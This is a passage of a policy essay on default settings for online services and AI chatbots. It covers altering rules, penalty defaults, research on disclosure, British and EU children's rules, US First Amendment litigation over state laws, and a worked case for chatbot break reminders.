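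A default's effect depends largely on what a person has to do to change it. Ian Ayres, a law professor at Yale, called these requirements "altering rules" in *Regulating Opt-Out* (2012). Some prevent mistakes, for instance by making people show that they understand what they are giving up. Others deliberately make a default hard to change because changing it would hurt someone else. An AI agent that asks before it spends money could let its owner turn off the question with one tap for purchases under $20, but require the owner to type in a limit for larger ones. Altering rules work only if they name the conduct they require or forbid, since a company can dispute the meaning of a vague rule for years.

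A default can also make a company reveal what it knows. In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), Ayres and Robert Gertner described "penalty defaults", which the better-informed party dislikes and can escape only by disclosing information. Their best-known example is *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an English case from 1854. A carrier delivered a mill's broken crankshaft late, and the mill stood idle. The court refused to award the lost profits because the carrier could not have known that the mill depended on that shaft. A miller who wants to be able to recover lost profits therefore has to tell the carrier beforehand what a delay will cost.

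A law could use the same method on AI developers. For example, it might require chatbots to start with memory off for all users until the developer publishes the error rate of its age prediction. The method works only if the developer dislikes the default more than the disclosure, and if a regulator or outside tester can check the figures, since few users will read them.

Setting different defaults for different groups can suit more people than a single default, if the company sorts people accurately enough. Suppose that 70% of one group want a protection and 20% of another group of the same size do. The best single default is to leave the protection off, which suits 55% of people. Separate defaults would suit 75% if the company sorted everyone correctly, and 65% (0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 25%) if it sorted 80% of them correctly. Below 60% accuracy, leaving the protection off for everyone would suit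 more people. This calculation assumes that giving people a protection they don't want is as bad as leaving it off for people who do want it, which is rarely true. It also leaves out the personal data that the company has to collect to sort people.

Public change logs let outsiders notice when a default changes. A useful entry gives the date, the old and new settings, the reason, the people affected and the way to switch back. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, so anyone can compare versions, but outsiders have to track changes to its other pages themselves. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks such pages, detected on 19 August that OpenAI had reorganised its safety page and replaced a 2025 item on parental controls with newer material. This kind of tracker can record changes to what a company writes but not to settings on its servers, so the log has to come from the company.

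An outcome test measures the harm a default was supposed to reduce, not how many people kept the setting. It needs a comparison group, which a company can create by leaving a small random share of users on the old default, if that is safe. A review date gives someone a reason to look at the results, and it works best if the rule expires unless someone renews it. Otherwise the date can pass without anyone acting.

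### What happens when people are told about a default

Defaults can influence people even when they know how the defaults are meant to work. In seven experiments reported in *Ethically Deployed Defaults* (2016), Mary Steffel, Elanor Williams and Ruth Pogacar told some participants how a default was meant to influence them. Participants thought the default fairer when this was disclosed, but it influenced them about as much as when it wasn't. They still concentrated on reasons for keeping the default. Asking them to spell out their preferences for either option did reduce its effect.

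Other researchers have also found that defaults still influence people who are told about them. George Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) had people fill in hypothetical instructions for their end-of-life medical care, and the default influenced even those who had been warned about it. Hendrik Bruns and colleagues (2018) used real money and found that a default raised contributions to climate protection. Disclosing the default's purpose or likely influence did not noticeably reduce those contributions.

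These results answer part of the autonomy objection, since a company can be open about a default without making it ineffective. They also mean that disclosure does little to protect people from a bad default. A developer that explains why it trains on conversations unless users object may seem fairer and still collect nearly as much data. Disclosure should have more effect when people distrust the company, because defaults from distrusted sources sometimes backfire, but these experiments did not test a technology company with a bad reputation.

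### Children's defaults in Britain and the European Union

Britain's Children's Code applies data protection law, including the GDPR's rule on privacy by default, to online services that under-18s are likely to use. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, has enforced it since September 2021. Settings must be "high privacy" by default unless the company can demonstrate a compelling reason for a different default, taking account of the child's best interests. Location tracking and most profiling must be off by default.

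The Code also contains altering rules. Companies should not nudge children into weakening their privacy, and should explain the risk when a child tries to change a setting. They should let the child choose between a permanent change and one that lasts only for the current session. Software updates should not reset the child's choice.

Steve Wood, a former deputy head of the regulator, counted 128 changes to children's safety and privacy that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap announced between 2017 and 2024. Announcements peaked in 2021, which suggests that the Code mattered. The count does not measure whether children were safer, and announced features do not always work, as the tests of Instagram showed.

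In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on protecting minors under the Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms open to minors to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. The guidelines recommend that minors' accounts be private by default, with autoplay, push notifications and "streaks" (counts of consecutive days of contact) turned off, and that platforms not activate AI chatbots for minors automatically. Platforms may meet the Act's requirement in other ways, but the Commission uses the guidelines to judge whether they comply.

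The guidelines cover features that keep children online as well as data, so they are closer than the British Code to people's worries about chatbots. But the duty behind them applies to platforms that spread their users' posts to the public, so it covers a chatbot inside a social network but may not cover one with its own app.

### The First Amendment and mandated defaults

The First Amendment gives American legislators less freedom. A rule that singles out speech for its content stands only if the state proves it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few rules pass. A content-neutral rule faces a milder test. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, has used these tests to challenge state laws on children's internet use.

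Virginia's one-hour limit was a very pure example of a mandated default, since a parent could raise or lower it. In *Attorney General Jay Jones Takes Steps to Keep Virginia’s Children Safe*, the Virginia Attorney General's Office presented the limit as an answer to companies that prey on children "through unlimited access to addictive feeds". The state argued in court that the limit was a reasonable restriction on the time, place and manner of speech.

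In *NetChoice v. Jones* (2026), Judge Patricia Tolliver Giles of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia blocked enforcement of Virginia's social media time limits less than two months after the law took effect. MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Virginia Time Limits For Social Media* reports that she accepted that the state had a compelling interest but thought the law burdened too much speech, because adults would also have to verify their age before reading lawful material. The law also treated similar speech differently by exempting some services that consist mainly of news, sport or entertainment.

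The federal order blocking enforcement of Virginia's one-hour default limit is preliminary and does not settle whether the law is constitutional (Kalau, 2026). Virginia's attorney general promised to appeal (Nuechterlein, 2026). Still, the judge blocked the limit even though parents could change it. Thaler and Sunstein's defence relies on people being able to opt out, but a court may first ask whether the state should create any obstacle at all.

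Several appeal courts have been more sympathetic to the states in cases about minors' access to social media. The Sixth Circuit sided with Ohio in June 2026. Masnick, who writes for Techdirt, attributed that ruling to "moral panic". In October the Eleventh Circuit rejected a challenge to Georgia's law, according to Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law Restricting Under-16-Year-Old Social Media* (2026). It also found Florida's restrictions likely to be constitutional, according to MediaPost's *Florida Social Media Restrictions Likely Constitutional, Court Rules* (2026).

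In *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, Johnson (2026) writes that the Ninth Circuit has largely rejected NetChoice's challenges to two California laws. Johnson advises Common Sense Media and filed a brief supporting California. In September 2025 the court upheld most of a law on addictive feeds, but it objected to a default that hid the number of "likes" from children, because that rule depended on the content they would see.

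The second law, California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, borrows from the British one. A lower court had blocked all of it, but the Ninth Circuit lifted most of that order in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026). NetChoice had challenged the law "on its face", so it had to show that a substantial number of the law's applications were unconstitutional compared with its legitimate ones. NetChoice had not gathered the evidence to show whom the law covered and what it would make them do, so a challenger with better evidence could still win.

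NetChoice says that five of the six provisions it challenged remain blocked. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, says that the ruling revives the duty to give children the most protective privacy settings by default. Both can be right, because the lower court had blocked that duty only as part of blocking the whole law. The firm adds that the state may be unable to enforce the law for some time.

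A ban on "dark patterns", designs that steer children into giving up their privacy, is among the provisions still blocked. The judges found that it did not clearly define what companies must not do. A legislature that wants to stop companies from talking people out of a default will have to describe the forbidden tactics.

On this record, American courts are more likely to uphold a default about who can see a child's data than one about how long a child may read or talk. In 2027 California will impose a two-hour limit on teenagers' use of companion chatbots, which is uncomfortably close to Virginia's limit. California's defence may depend on whether judges decide that a chatbot's output is speech.

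### A chatbot without a personality, by default

Free speech would also be the first obstacle to a more ambitious proposal. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Introducing a Non-Personified Chatbot Default Setting as a Safety Guardrail for Minors* asks Congress to make chatbots impersonal for all users under 18 unless a verified guardian decides otherwise. The chatbot would consistently identify itself as an automated system and use an informational tone. It could still explain algebra in plain language, but it would not express emotions, form bonds, promise loyalty or simulate a personality.

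ChatGPT's version for teenagers already bars romance and stops the chatbot from claiming to have feelings, and parents cannot lift these limits. The proposal would restrict a chatbot's tone much more but give guardians more control over it. It would also let a company start teenagers on a personified style if the Federal Trade Commission had found its safety testing robust. The rule is a kind of penalty default because a developer that wants a friendly persona has to produce the safety evidence.

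The evidence for the rule itself is weaker. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a study in which adolescents who preferred a "relational" chatbot had higher stress and anxiety than those who preferred a plain one. But anxious teenagers may simply like a warmer chatbot, and some may benefit from it. A rule on tone would also restrict the sentences a company's product may produce, so if judges decided that those sentences were speech, they would probably treat it as a rule about content.

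Congress could begin with the narrowest part, a default against chatbots promising loyalty or lasting commitment, since they don't need to make such promises to help with homework. Before regulating jokes and first-person pronouns, it could have researchers randomly assign teenagers, with their parents' consent, to chatbots with a plain or a warm style.

### A worked example: break reminders for adults

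California already requires companion chatbots to remind minors to take breaks. Since August 2025, ChatGPT has occasionally reminded adults to take breaks during long sessions, at times OpenAI chooses. Should every chatbot remind every adult by default, say after two hours of continuous conversation?

The purpose is to help people notice when they have gone on longer than they meant to. There is some evidence that this matters. In a four-week trial of 981 people, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI (2025) found that those who used ChatGPT more also reported more loneliness and emotional dependence. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use.

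Evidence that a reminder would help comes mostly from other fields. Michael Auer and colleagues (2014) studied a message that appeared on an online slot machine after 1,000 consecutive games. Several times as many sessions ended at that point after the message was introduced, but they were still fewer than 1% of the sessions that reached 1,000 games.

Even a small effect may justify the reminder if the interruption is brief. Suppose 1,000 adults see the reminder and each loses five seconds, for a total of about 83 minutes, and that anyone who stops and is glad of it gains an hour. The reminder is then worthwhile if two of the 1,000 benefit. But a programmer who loses track of a problem may lose a minute or more. If each person loses a minute, the total is nearly 17 hours, and 17 people in 1,000 would have to benefit. The slot machine study gives no reason to expect that many.

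The answer is therefore no for all adults, but yes for personal conversations. The details could look like this:

| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Help adults notice that a conversation has lasted longer than they intended |
| Evidence | Weak: heavy use goes with loneliness, but the cause is unclear, and similar messages stop few gamblers |
| Default | On after two hours of personal conversation; off in work accounts and while an agent is carrying out a task |
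| Who can change it | The user, with one tap on the reminder itself; the company, with a dated entry in a public log |
| Cost of error | If wrongly on, seconds of annoyance or some lost concentration; if wrongly off, hours that people regret and perhaps deeper dependence |
| Measure of success | The share of people with long sessions who say a week later that they spent more time than they meant to, compared with a random group who saw no reminder |
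| Review date | Twelve months after launch; the reminder then starts off unless the company publishes results that justify it |

A trial would not be difficult. If 20% of people without reminders regretted the time they had spent, about 6,000 people in each group would be enough to reliably detect a fall to 18%. A large developer could recruit them in a day. It should keep the comparison group until the review.

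The law should not yet require break reminders for adults. A legal duty would be hard to repeal and could be challenged in court. In November 2026, NetChoice sued New York over a law that will make websites display warnings written by the state (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*). A state that still wanted to require break reminders would have a stronger legal position if it let companies choose their own words.

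Several findings would change these decisions:

- If fewer than two people in 1,000 stopped and were glad of it, the reminder should start off for everyone.
- If programmers and other workers hardly noticed the interruption, it could start on for them as well.
- If people in distress left conversations that were guiding them towards help, the chatbot should hold the reminder back in those conversations.
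- If the trial found that reminders reduced dependence or self-harm among the heaviest users, the case for a legal duty would become much stronger, and a state could reasonably ask whether a reminder that disappears with one tap is enough.
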